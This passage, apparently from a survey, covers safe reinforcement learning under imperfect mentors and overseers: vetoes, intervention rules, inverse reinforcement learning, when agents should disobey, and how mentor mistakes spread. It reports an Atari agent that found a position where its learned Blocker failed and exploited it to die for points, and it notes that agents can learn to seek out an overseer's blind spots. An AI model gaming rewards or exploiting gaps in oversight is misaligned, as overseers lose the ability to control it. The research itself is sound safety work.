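A person watching the agent may foresee a danger that has not yet happened and so is missing from records of past behaviour. People can also judge actions that they would never have taken themselves. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* that Usain Bolt's coach does not need to run faster than he does. A mentor that blocks or scores actions could therefore give the agent information about C and D that a mentor that only plays A and B cannot.

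### Blocking dangerous actions

Suppose the mentor in the four-action example recognizes when the agent is about to play D and substitutes A. The agent can then try each action once, earning 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 for A, B and C, and 0.5 for the blocked D. If it plays C from then on, it earns 998.8 over 1,000 steps, compared with the mentor's 530, and never enters the trap. The mentor doesn't need to know that C is the best action, only that it is harmless. A mentor that can't tell C from D has to block both, so B is the best action left to the agent.

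Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this kind of veto on agents learning to play Atari video games. The procedure had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
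3. The Blocker took over from the person and supervised the agent from then on.

Losing an Atari game causes no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes, and the agent mastered the game |
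| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes, and the agent played well |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. It even stopped every attempt by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1, where it scored more than on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to block this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to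 the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

At the remaining rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame, an agent without resets would still have a 63% chance of dying within 10,000 frames. An agent can learn under a veto without resets as long as the veto blocks every catastrophe, as it did in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the agent could keep learning only because the game restarted.

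Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never seemed to approach zero. In Pong, the cause appeared to be *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier learning as it keeps training. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers stopped the learning and had the agent always take its most probable action, it no longer attempted catastrophic actions. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need the veto permanently.

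### What the overseer has to recognize

A person could avert any of these catastrophes at the last moment, for example by moving the Pong paddle up just before it entered the forbidden zone, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Other failures begin much earlier. In Pong, the decisive error may occur hundreds of frames before the player loses the point. To prevent the loss, an overseer would have to recognize that error, which takes a much better understanding of the game.

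As Cohen, Catt and Hutter observed, a mentor may also avoid a danger that it can't recognize. The mentor's habits then protect an agent that follows precedent, but not one that may do anything the mentor doesn't block. In the four-action example, a mentor that doesn't recognize that D is dangerous will let the agent play it on its first try, even though the mentor would never have played D itself.

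Oversight also takes a lot of time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it made only about one attempt in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days, so overseeing a cautious agent takes much longer. The researchers estimated that *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, would take at least a year of human attention.

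Later systems for physical tasks let people take control and correct the agent. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most of these systems still rely on the operator to monitor the agent, decide when to step in and supply the correction. RLIF requires less skill from the operator, who only has to notice that something is going wrong, because it treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and does not assume that the correction is nearly optimal. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning agent to decide when to intervene and to supply the corrections, but it keeps human takeover as a safety backstop, and the Road Runner failure is a good reason to do so.

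### Improving on the mentor's own scores

A veto only separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Scores can also show the agent which acceptable action is better. Let Q^m(s, a) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and the mentor makes every later choice. Let V^m(s) be the total if the mentor also makes the first choice. These totals leave out the factor 1 − γ from the first section. The *advantage* of the action is

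A^m(s, a) = Q^m(s, a) − V^m(s)

The *performance difference lemma* relates these one-step advantages to a whole life under another policy π:

V^π − V^m = E[A^m(s, a)]/(1 − γ)

Both values are from the same starting state. The expectation is over the states that π visits and the actions it takes there, with step t weighted by (1 − γ)γ^t. To see why the lemma holds, write each advantage as the expected immediate reward plus the change in the mentor's value, and add them up along the agent's path:

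(r₀ + γV₁ − V₀) + γ(r₁ + γV₂ − V₁) + γ²(r₂ + γV₃ − V₂) + …

Here Vₜ is the mentor's value in the state the agent reaches at step t. Every V after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving the agent's total discounted reward minus V₀, the mentor's value at the start.

A student that departs from its mentor only when the advantage is positive therefore does at least as well as the mentor. It does better if it finds an action with positive advantage in any state it visits. In the four-action example with γ = 0.99, the mentor's value is 0.53/0.01 = 53.

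| Action | Advantage of playing it once | Change in value from always playing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.03 | −3 |
| B | 0.27 | 27 |
| C | 0.47 | 47 |
| D | −53 | −53 |

Repeating D does not increase the loss, because once the agent is in the trap it has nothing more to lose. D's score is so much worse than the others that a very rough estimate would rule it out, but choosing between A and B requires estimating each score to within about 0.15.

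The lemma holds for a single life without resets, but the agent needs a source of scores. It can estimate the advantages of A and B by watching the mentor. For C and D, it needs either a mentor that can score actions nobody has tried or trial runs that include D. Trial runs in the real world would require resets.

A positive advantage also doesn't guarantee that an action is safe. Suppose B is fatal once in every 1,000 plays, as in the last example of the previous section. With γ = 0.99, B's advantage is still about 0.22, so the student would always play it and raise its risk of death. With γ = 0.9999, the advantage is about −2.1 and the student would avoid B. The mentor's scores protect the student from a rare danger only if they give enough weight to later rewards.

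### Poor mentors and several mentors

The scores assume that the mentor makes all the later choices, so they can undervalue an action that helps only if the student follows it up well. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem for tasks such as labelling the words in a sentence. Its algorithm tries each possible next choice, then lets either the teacher or the student finish the task. The teacher's results help the student keep up with a good teacher, and the student's own results let it improve on a poor one. Trying several choices from the same point requires resetting to that point, which is trivial when labelling a sentence.

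With several mentors, the student can use f(s), the highest value that any of them would achieve from state s. It chooses the action with the highest expected r + γf(s′), where s′ is the next state. This expected value is at least f(s), because the student could copy the mentor that is best in s, and f(s′) is never below that mentor's own value in s′. The same cancellation as before then shows that the student does at least as well from the starting state as the best mentor would.

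The student can do much better than any single mentor. Suppose a reward lies behind two doors, and one mentor can open only the first door while the other can open only the second. Each mentor earns nothing alone. But f is high behind the first door because the second mentor could reach the reward from there, so the student learns to open the first door and then the second.

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two algorithms that combine mentors in a related way, MAMBA (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) and RPI (Liu and colleagues, 2024). Both imitate a mentor only in states where the mentor's estimated value exceeds the learner's. RPI learns these values from trial runs by each mentor. In the door example, the second mentor would have to start some of its runs behind the first door, because it could never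 get past that door alone.

### When should the mentor take over?

A mentor that supervises a student needs a rule for when to intervene. The obvious rule, taking over whenever the student acts differently from the mentor, can stop the student from discovering better actions. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car behind a slow vehicle. The student tries to overtake, but the cautious mentor would stay behind. The mentor takes over every time, so the student never finishes overtaking and can't learn how much reward it would bring.

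Their version of this rule averages log π(a), the logarithm of the student's probability for each action, over the mentor's choices. The mentor takes over if this average is too low. With a threshold of −0.7, the student in the four-action example can play B only about half the time, for an average reward of 0.65. If it plays B more often, the mentor takes over and the average reward falls back to 0.53.

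Xue and colleagues prove that under this rule the shared policy's return can differ from the mentor's by at most

√2 (1 − β) √(H − ε)/(1 − γ)²

for rewards between 0 and 1. Here β is the mentor's share of control, weighted by how much the two policies disagree, H measures how varied the mentor's choices are, and ε is the threshold. This is weak evidence of a cap. With γ = 0.99, no two policies can differ by more than 100, and the bound is below 100 only if (1 − β)√(H − ε) is below about 0.007. The overtaking example and the experiments make a stronger case.

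Their alternative, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), uses the mentor's values. The mentor takes over only if

V^m(s) − E[Q^m(s, a)] > ε

where the expectation is over the student's choices. While the student is in control, its expected advantage is never below −ε, and while the mentor is in control it is zero. By the performance difference lemma, the shared policy's value is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ) below the mentor's. The rule sets no upper limit, so a student may always play B or C.

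However, the rule averages over everything the student might do. A student that plays B 99.5% of the time and D 0.5% has an expected advantage of about 0.004, so the mentor would not intervene, and the student would have a more than 99% chance of entering the trap within 1,000 steps. The guarantee still holds, because the student's discounted reward is slightly above the mentor's. Checking each action after the student chooses it would block D every time.

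To account for safety directly, Xue and colleagues subtract η times a safety cost from the reward. If C is the total expected discounted cost and J the total expected discounted reward, then

C(shared) ≤ C(mentor) + ε/(η(1 − γ)) + [J(shared) − J(mentor)]/η

The last term lets the permitted danger grow as the student outperforms the mentor. Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and the student gains 47 by always playing C. The shared policy's cost may then exceed the mentor's by up to 57/η. If entering the trap has a cost of 1, η must be at least 5,700 to limit the extra cost to 0.01. The designer can make the bound as strict as necessary by raising η, but must decide in advance how much reward a catastrophe is worth.

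Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in a driving simulator, with 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. Reward depended on speed, distance and reaching the destination, and each crash or departure from the lane counted as one safety violation. The mentors were driving programs whose training had stopped at a high, medium or low level of performance. TS2C reached its final performance within 200,000 steps with every mentor, and outperformed the weaker ones. Two earlier methods, including EGPO, which intervenes when actions differ, remained limited by the medium and low mentors and had more safety violations during training.

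EGPO did best in a simple pendulum task, where small adjustments to the mentor's actions were enough. It did very badly when the mentor's actions varied little, because more of the student's actions then looked unlike the mentor's. A consistent mentor can therefore restrict the student more than an erratic one, even if it is no safer.

The TS2C theorem doesn't require resets if the mentor's values are exact, but the experiments relied on resets. To estimate the values, the researchers first had the mentor drive for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions. They trained ten networks on the results and made the mentor take over when the networks disagreed too much. Random noise is a reasonable way to learn about nearby actions in a simulator, but in the four-action example it could make the mentor play D. TS2C also needs a reward signal.

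### Learning from an expert that always fails

Affinita and colleagues use an imperfect expert to help a learner find rewards, and then remove the expert. Their method divides each training episode into blocks, usually of 100 steps, and randomly assigns each block to the expert or the learner. The expert's share of the blocks rises when its blocks bring more reward than the learner's from similar starting points, and falls as the learner catches up. The learner also imitates the expert during the expert's blocks. A small penalty for using the expert ensures that the expert is eventually removed. Without this penalty, the expert kept some control in 13 of 25 simulated movement tasks, which held the learner at the expert's level.

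Across those 25 tasks, the experts averaged about 60% of the best return any method achieved. The learners averaged about 96% after 20 million steps, compared with 78% for learners trained without an expert. In one grid task with lava, the expert scored 0.15 and the learner 0.42. Another method reached 0.64 on that task by reducing the expert's share on a fixed schedule.

In the most striking result, an agent on a simulated frozen lake learned to reach a goal that its expert never reached. A third of the lake is holes, and the agent has to follow a winding route of 123 cells to earn any reward. With probability 0.3, the ice turns the agent's push by 90 degrees. The expert plans the shortest route without allowing for slipping, and that route passes close to the holes. The learner kept to the expert's general route but learned to avoid the holes. After training, it reached the goal alone in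 98.5% of episodes, compared with 28% and 4% for two other methods that used the same expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning never reached the goal.

The expert on the lake guided the learner but didn't protect it from falling. The method chooses whether the expert or the learner is in control without looking at the state, so the expert can't step in when the learner approaches a hole, and the expert would often fall in itself. Training lasted 20 million steps and no attempt could exceed 700 steps, so the learner needed at least 28,000 attempts. Affinita and colleagues report success rates after training but not how many training attempts ended in a hole. At the start, neither the expert nor the untrained learner could reach the goal. Each fall restarted the attempt, and without these resets the first fall would have ended the training. Even the trained learner, which fails in 1.5% of episodes,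 has only about an even chance of completing 46 crossings in a row.

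## Can an agent infer what its mentor was trying to do and do it better?

The agent on the frozen lake could overtake its expert because it earned a reward for reaching the goal. For many tasks, nobody can write down such a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they drive competently but doubt they could specify a reward function for driving well. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent watches a mentor and looks for a reward function that explains the mentor's behaviour. It may then score higher on that function than the mentor does.

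### Matching the mentor or beating it

Like Lindner and colleagues, Abbeel and Ng describe each policy by its *feature totals*, the expected discounted sums of features such as collisions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a random policy.
2. It finds the weights under which the mentor beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
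3. It computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the margin is at most ε, then mixes the policies on the list to match the mentor's feature totals as closely as possible.

Two policies with the same feature totals have the same value under any weights. An agent that matches the mentor's totals therefore does about as well as the mentor, even if it never finds the true weights, but it can't do better.

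Suppose the agent in the four-action example can't see the reward, but can see two features of each action, output and quality. The true reward is the average of the two features. We'll leave C and D aside for now.

| Behaviour | Output | Quality | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The mentor (A 90%, B 10%) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

An agent that matches the mentor's totals has to play B 10% of the time, and earns 0.53.

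Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, add the assumption that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it never lowers the reward. The weights w are then non-negative and add up to 1. The agent plays a game against an opponent that picks the weights least favourable to it:

v = max over policies, min over weights, of [w·μ(agent) − w·μ(mentor)]

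Here μ stands for the feature totals. Always playing B raises output by 0.45 per step and quality by 0.09. The opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on quality, so the agent gains at least 0.09 whatever the true weights are. With equal weights it gains 0.27.

The number v is never negative. If the opponent had to commit to its weights first, the agent could choose the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the mentor. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't change the value of the game.

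The guaranteed gain depends on knowing the signs. A designer who isn't sure whether more quality is good has to list both quality and its negative. B's gain of 0.09 on one is then a loss of 0.09 on the other, so the agent's safest choice is to play B exactly as often as the mentor does. The agent also copies the mentor if B's quality is 0.5 instead of 0.7, because it can't rule out that quality is all that matters, even though B would still be better under the true weights.

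Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One mentor drove fast and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mentor | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Agent matching the fast mentor | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
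| Agent playing the game against the fast mentor | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad mentor | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Agent matching the bad mentor | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Agent playing the game against the bad mentor | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Agent playing the game with no mentor | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The agent was less safe with the fast mentor than with no mentor. A goal that rewards only speed is admissible, so an agent that has to do at least as well as this mentor can't slow down to avoid a crash. The fast mentor already had perfect scores for speed and staying on the road, so v was zero. The theorem therefore didn't guarantee the drop in collisions that the algorithm achieved.

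These agents knew what each action would do. When an agent has to learn this from the mentor's runs, Syed and Schapire have it assume that any action the mentor rarely takes leads to a "dead state". The agent then treats both C and D as fatal and chooses between A and B.

### When should an agent disobey?

A person can also direct an agent by giving orders, and the orders are evidence of what the person wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who knows the weights on the features and an agent that doesn't. In each round the person orders an action and the agent decides whether to obey. The person is *noisily rational*, which means that

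P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

The person almost always orders the best action when β is near 0, and orders nearly at random when β is very large. If there are two options, worth 1 and 0, and β = 1, the person orders the better one 73% of the time. An agent that always obeys therefore averages 0.73, while one that has learned the weights from earlier orders and acts on them averages 1.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best agent acts on its average estimate of the weights, given all the orders so far. Its expected reward in every round is at least that of an obedient agent, because it can always choose to obey. The two agents behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. With a less rational person, the best agent's advantage is eventually larger, but it grows more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

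The proof assumes that the agent has the right model of the person, but the noisily rational model doesn't fit the four-action mentor, which favors A out of habit. Under that model, someone who plays A nine times as often as B must value A more, by β ln 9, or about 2.2β. The agent would therefore always play A and earn 0.5, less than the mentor's 0.53. Milli and colleagues show that an agent using the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders most probable, acts the same way even if it has the wrong β. That doesn't help here, because the agent would infer that A is better whatever β is.

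Errors about the features can also make an agent do worse than one that simply obeys. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten actions and normally ten features, by giving the agent too many features or too few. With irrelevant extra features, the agent obeyed more often than it should have, but it still did better than a blindly obedient agent, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum possible. With features missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient agent. For example, suppose an agent knows only that people want to save time and fuel, and its owner orders a detour because a bridge is unsafe. The detour takes more of both, so no goal the agent can represent explains the order, and it drives over the bridge.

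Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often a maximum-likelihood estimate based on a single order would have led it to follow that order. If its model is right, this should happen nearly every time. If it happens less often, the agent keeps obeying. In the simulations, this agent did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. But the test can detect a missing feature only if it affects the orders in those ten rounds. If the bridge is unsafe one day in 1,000, the test has about a 1% chance of including an unsafe day.

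Each round in this analysis is also independent of the others, so an agent that wrongly disobeys loses only that round's reward. Milli and colleagues recommend that agents err on the side of obedience for now, and their case is stronger in a world with traps.

### Learning from ranked and degraded demonstrations

An agent can learn more about a goal if it knows which of the mentor's attempts were better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to score states so that better runs get higher totals. If the network gives two runs totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, it predicts that run j is the better one with probability

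exp(Rⱼ)/(exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

The researchers adjusted the network to fit the known ranking, then trained an agent to maximize its scores. For each of eight Atari games, they used 12 demonstrations by partly trained programs. In the best of three training attempts, the agent beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 32,346 in Q*bert, where the best scored 800. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

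These rankings came from the true scores. When paid workers compared videos instead, they ranked between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the agent still outperformed the demonstrator in five games.

The Q*bert agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. Its learned scores tracked the real ones poorly in that game, as they did in Hero. Trying to exceed the mentor with a poor estimate of the goal therefore led to a huge success in Q*bert and total failure in Hero. The agent could take that risk safely because the games restarted.

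Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a ranking. Their method, D-REX, copies the mentor, adds more and more random actions to the copy, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. They report that it can significantly surpass the demonstrator in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. They also prove that an agent is sure to beat the demonstrations if

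mentor's shortfall from the optimum > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

where d is the largest difference between the agent's feature totals and the optimal policy's, and e is the largest error in the learned reward in any state. A worse mentor makes the condition easier to meet. With C available, the four-action mentor falls short by 0.47 per step, so if d is 0, errors of up to 0.235 are tolerable. But this limit applies to every state, including those that appear in no demonstration.

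D-REX would be a bad choice for the four-action agent. With 10% random actions, the copy plays D in 2.5% of steps and reaches the trap after 40 steps on average. Even in a safe simulator, D-REX would still tend to undervalue C. The mentor never plays C, so C appears only in runs with added noise, and D-REX treats anything that becomes more common with noise as a sign of a worse run.

These results date from 2019. Later methods get the ranking from a different source or don't use one. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimates how performance falls as noise increases instead of assuming it, and reports an average improvement of 87.5% over D-REX on three robot tasks. *PROF* (2025) still uses noisy runs, but uses them to rank candidate reward functions in a framework built on a language model. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) goes back to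 copying but gives less weight to the parts of a robot demonstration where the operator made a mistake. For language models, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns to score reasoning from expert examples alone.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove that ranking methods can keep a constant error even when the demonstrations allow a nearly perfect answer. Their alternative requires an upper limit on how far each mentor falls short of the optimum. The agent keeps only the reward functions under which no mentor exceeds its limit, so each added mentor can narrow the set. In one test, 20 mentors crossed a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each mentor knew only one shortcut. The truly optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the optimum under the reward inferred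 from one mentor, and 0.043 short under the reward inferred from all 20. A standard method that assumes noisily rational mentors stayed near 0.55, because it treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour.

### Reasons that never show in behaviour

A goal inferred from behaviour may leave out why the mentor never does something. Cohen and colleagues write in their work on online imitation that if the mentor's probability of some event is zero, there may be "an arbitrarily good reason for that". The four-action mentor never plays C because it hasn't discovered it and never plays D because D is ruinous, but its behaviour is the same in both cases.

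Ranking the mentor's runs doesn't solve this. Brown and colleagues calculate that about seven random comparisons would remove 99% of the ambiguity about the reward, but comparisons between a careful mentor's runs aren't random. No run contains a catastrophe, so avoiding catastrophes can't explain why one run is better than another. D-REX even treats a feature as probably irrelevant if it is equally common at every noise level. The agent may then correctly infer everything the runs reveal about the mentor's goal and pursue that goal by playing D.

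An agent that stays uncertain about the goal takes less risk, but if it averages over possible goals it still gambles, just as Mentee would follow an 85% reliable tip about C. Syed and Schapire's worst-case agent is safer. Since the opponent may put all the weight on any one feature, the agent can't do worse than the mentor on any of them, apart from a small error. If staying out of the trap is a listed feature and the agent knows where each action leads, it keeps the mentor's safety and can still play C. The guaranteed gain is zero because the mentor is already perfect on that feature, so the designer has to add a rule that prefers improvements on the others. The agent loses this protection if the list omits the trap or if it can't tell C from D.

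The agent could also infer the mentor's constraints separately from the mentor's goal, as with the safe sets described earlier. Kim and colleagues offer a mild version, which penalizes reward functions that make unobserved actions look optimal. As with the safe sets, a strict rule excludes both C and D, while a looser one only lowers the risk because it relies on knowing which differences matter. The mentor can supply some of that knowledge by explaining its choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) presents a method that learns from people's choices between pairs of runs and their reasons for those choices. A mentor could use such a reason to warn of a danger that appears in none of its runs, if it knows about the danger.

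Deferring to the mentor on novel actions gives the strongest protection. The agent uses the inferred goal only to choose among actions that the mentor might take according to every plausible model, and otherwise queries the mentor. Kosoy's delegating agent follows the same rule, which preserves the mentor's safety as long as the correct model of the mentor is among the plausible ones. If the agent has inferred that B serves the goal better than A, it can earn 0.8, but it can play C only if the mentor also judges proposals and can tell C from D.

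## What happens when the mentor makes mistakes?

Deferring to the mentor protects an agent only as far as the mentor's own choices are safe. Human mentors make mistakes, and the guarantees in the earlier sections respond very differently to different kinds:

1. *Mediocre choices.* The mentor is safe but often plays A when B is better.
2. *Random slips.* The mentor occasionally plays D by accident.
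3. *Inconsistent answers.* The mentor answers the same question differently on different occasions, although none of the answers is dangerous.
4. *A blind spot.* The mentor regularly does something dangerous without knowing it.
5. *Incompetence in strange situations.* The mentor is reliable in its own life but not in situations that the agent has created.

Mediocre choices do the least damage. All the main guarantees allow for such choices, which mostly affect how far the agent can improve. Kosoy's agent can approach the optimum with a mentor that makes the best choice 10% of the time, while a pure imitator stays at the mentor's average. The other four faults can make the agent unsafe.

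### Matching a risky mentor

Suppose a mentor has one chance in 10,000 of causing a catastrophe at each step. It avoids a catastrophe for 10,000 steps with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so its chance of causing one in that time is about 63%. An agent with the same risk has no regret against this mentor.

To compare the agent's risk of catastrophe with the mentor's, Plaut and colleagues multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, then subtract the logarithm of the agent's product from the logarithm of the mentor's. If the mentor's product is 0.37 and the expected difference is 0.03, the agent avoids catastrophe with probability at least 0.37 × e^(−0.03), or about 36%. The agent adds almost no risk to the mentor's, but nearly two runs in three can still end in catastrophe.

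If a mentor is dangerous only because it sometimes plays D by accident, an agent can reduce the risk by letting the mentor choose in fewer steps. An agent that lets the mentor choose in 500 of its 10,000 steps and plays A in the rest has about a 5% chance of entering the trap. The cautious imitator may benefit less, because it can reproduce the mentor's slips at up to the mentor's own rate, and a quantilizer can make them up to 1/q times as frequent.

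### How D passes the delegating agent's check

Kosoy's agent takes an action without asking the mentor when every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor a positive probability of taking it. A probability of 1 in 10,000 meets this condition just as well as 90% does.

In the example with three unlabelled buttons, the agent knew that they were A, B and D but not which was which. Suppose the mentor now presses D once in 10,000 steps, and all six hypotheses correctly include this habit. The check then fails as follows:

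1. Every hypothesis gives every button a positive probability, so all three buttons pass before the mentor has pressed any of them.
2. The agent draws a hypothesis and presses the button that this hypothesis labels B. One time in three, the button is really D.
3. If the button turns out to be A, two hypotheses remain, and they disagree about which of the other buttons is D. Both buttons still pass. When the agent next tries one of them, it presses D half the time.

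The agent's total chance of entering the trap is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. The mentor's habit exposes the mentor to a 0.01% risk per step, but it makes an agent that was perfectly safe equally likely to end up in Heaven or Hell.

The agent would be safer here with a false list of hypotheses in which the mentor never slips. It would delegate until the mentor pressed B, and the mentor would press D first only 0.1% of the time. But a false list can also mislead the agent. Suppose a dangerous button does no harm nine times out of ten, and the mentor presses it by mistake but no harm follows. Every hypothesis in which that button is dangerous assigned zero probability to the press, so Bayes' rule eliminates those hypotheses and the agent treats the button as proven safe.

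Kosoy's proof relies on the mentor's safety twice, for the actions that pass the check and for those the mentor takes during delegation. Because both kinds of action are safe, the expected long-run value stays constant and the agent can lose only recoverable reward. A mentor's mistake that leads into a trap destroys long-run value, and the regret bound has no term for that loss.

### When a slip sets a precedent

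The agents of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen avoid causing events that have never happened. Once a mentor's mistake has caused an event, the event is no longer new, so the agents no longer avoid it for that reason. This makes no difference if the mistake leads into an inescapable trap, but many harms, such as chemical spills, can happen repeatedly.

Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on an imaginary world in which every reward after the first spill is 0. If the mentor causes a spill and the agent then receives a positive reward, that reward rules out the imaginary world, and its weight drops to zero. A second spill would also be unprecedented, and in another imaginary world every reward after it is 0, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would still avoid causing one. But this second world generally has a longer description and a lower prior weight, so β has to be even closer to 1.

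Ebtekar and Cohen's agent needs 36 precedents if L is 1,000 times its minimum. A mentor that slips once in 10,000 steps sets that many in about 360,000 steps in control. With γ = 0.99, random hand-overs give the mentor those steps within the first half-million steps of the agent's life. To require about 1,000 precedents, L would have to be roughly 100,000 times its minimum, and the mentor would set that many after about 10 million steps in control. Because random hand-overs never stop, a mentor that keeps slipping at a constant rate eventually sets any fixed number of precedents.

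Adding mentors weakens this protection, because an event is off limits only while every mentor avoids it. If ten mentors each have a different dangerous habit, the agent can acquire all ten.

### Answers that fit no policy

Most of the schemes tolerate inconsistent answers from the mentor. The cautious imitator and Cohen and Hutter's agent allow for mentors that choose at random or whose choices depend on everything that has happened so far, so their models can include a mentor that becomes careless when tired. The Golden Handcuffs agent doesn't model its mentors at all. Kosoy's mentor can also choose at random, but with fixed probabilities in each state, so tiredness would have to be part of the state.

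Plaut and colleagues need to assume more about the mentor, namely that it gives one fixed answer in each state and that these answers match some policy in a known set. Learning theorists call this assumption *realizability*. Without it, a learner that sees every answer is typically guaranteed to make at most on the order of √T more errors over T steps than the best policy in the set. Plaut and colleagues say that such bounds are too weak for their final result.

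Their one-dimensional example shows why. The agent runs for a million steps, trains on about 32,000 answers and has a familiarity threshold of 0.001.

| | Answers fit a policy in the set | Answers fit no policy in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the error bound | T/k | T/√k |
| Errors, ignoring constants and logarithms | 32 | 5,600 |
| Limit on the total added risk | 0.032L | 5.6L |

Here k is the number of training answers. With L = 1, the limit on the probability is 5.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With these settings, the limit also grows in proportion to T^(1/8). The 5,600 errors are in addition to the best policy's own errors. The original four-action mentor plays B at random 10% of the time, so the best fixed policy, "always A", mispredicts about 100,000 of a million answers.

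A slip can also disable the check for unfamiliar states, which requires only one nearby stored answer with the same action. If the mentor answers D by mistake in an unfamiliar state and the agent survives, D passes the check in every state within the threshold distance of that one. The agent then avoids D there only if its learner doesn't propose it. A slip affects the learner less, because each answer that contradicts a policy only divides that policy's weight by e. A good policy contradicted by ten slips still has about 22,000 times the weight of a policy contradicted 20 times.

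*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies noisy experts. It derives better guarantees for *on-policy distillation*, where the expert gives feedback on the student's own attempts, than for learning from a fixed record of the expert's behaviour. It also covers experts with fixed answers and unknown corruptions. The experiments use modular addition and school mathematics, where a bad attempt does no lasting harm. In a world with traps, the student's own attempts would also need safeguards.

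### Blind spots

A mentor's blind spot is more dangerous than an occasional slip because the mentor makes the same mistake consistently, so more observations only make the agent more confident that the mentor approves.

An imitator takes on the mentor's unnoticed risks unchanged. An agent that improves on its mentor usually does so by repeating some of the mentor's actions more often, so it also takes their unnoticed risks more often. In the earlier example where B is fatal once in every 1,000 plays, always playing B raised the chance of death within 1,000 steps from 10% to 63%. Quantilization, delegation and learning from records can all lead an agent to repeat a risky action in this way. An overseer's blind spot may be worse, because the agent can learn to seek it out, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a place where the Blocker failed to stop it.

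*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) compares two kinds of bad advice in simulations. A "mistaken" expert gave the right answer some of the time and otherwise picked a wrong action at random. This made learning much slower, and at worst the agent gained nothing from the advice. An adversarial expert made consistent errors, giving answers suited to a different world. When this expert was rarely right, the agent came to believe it was in that other world, and its regret exceeded that of an agent with no advice.

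### Taking over in a situation the mentor would have avoided

A mentor may be safe only because it never gets into situations it can't handle. An agent may get into such a situation and then hand control to the mentor, a problem Ebtekar and Cohen leave unsolved.

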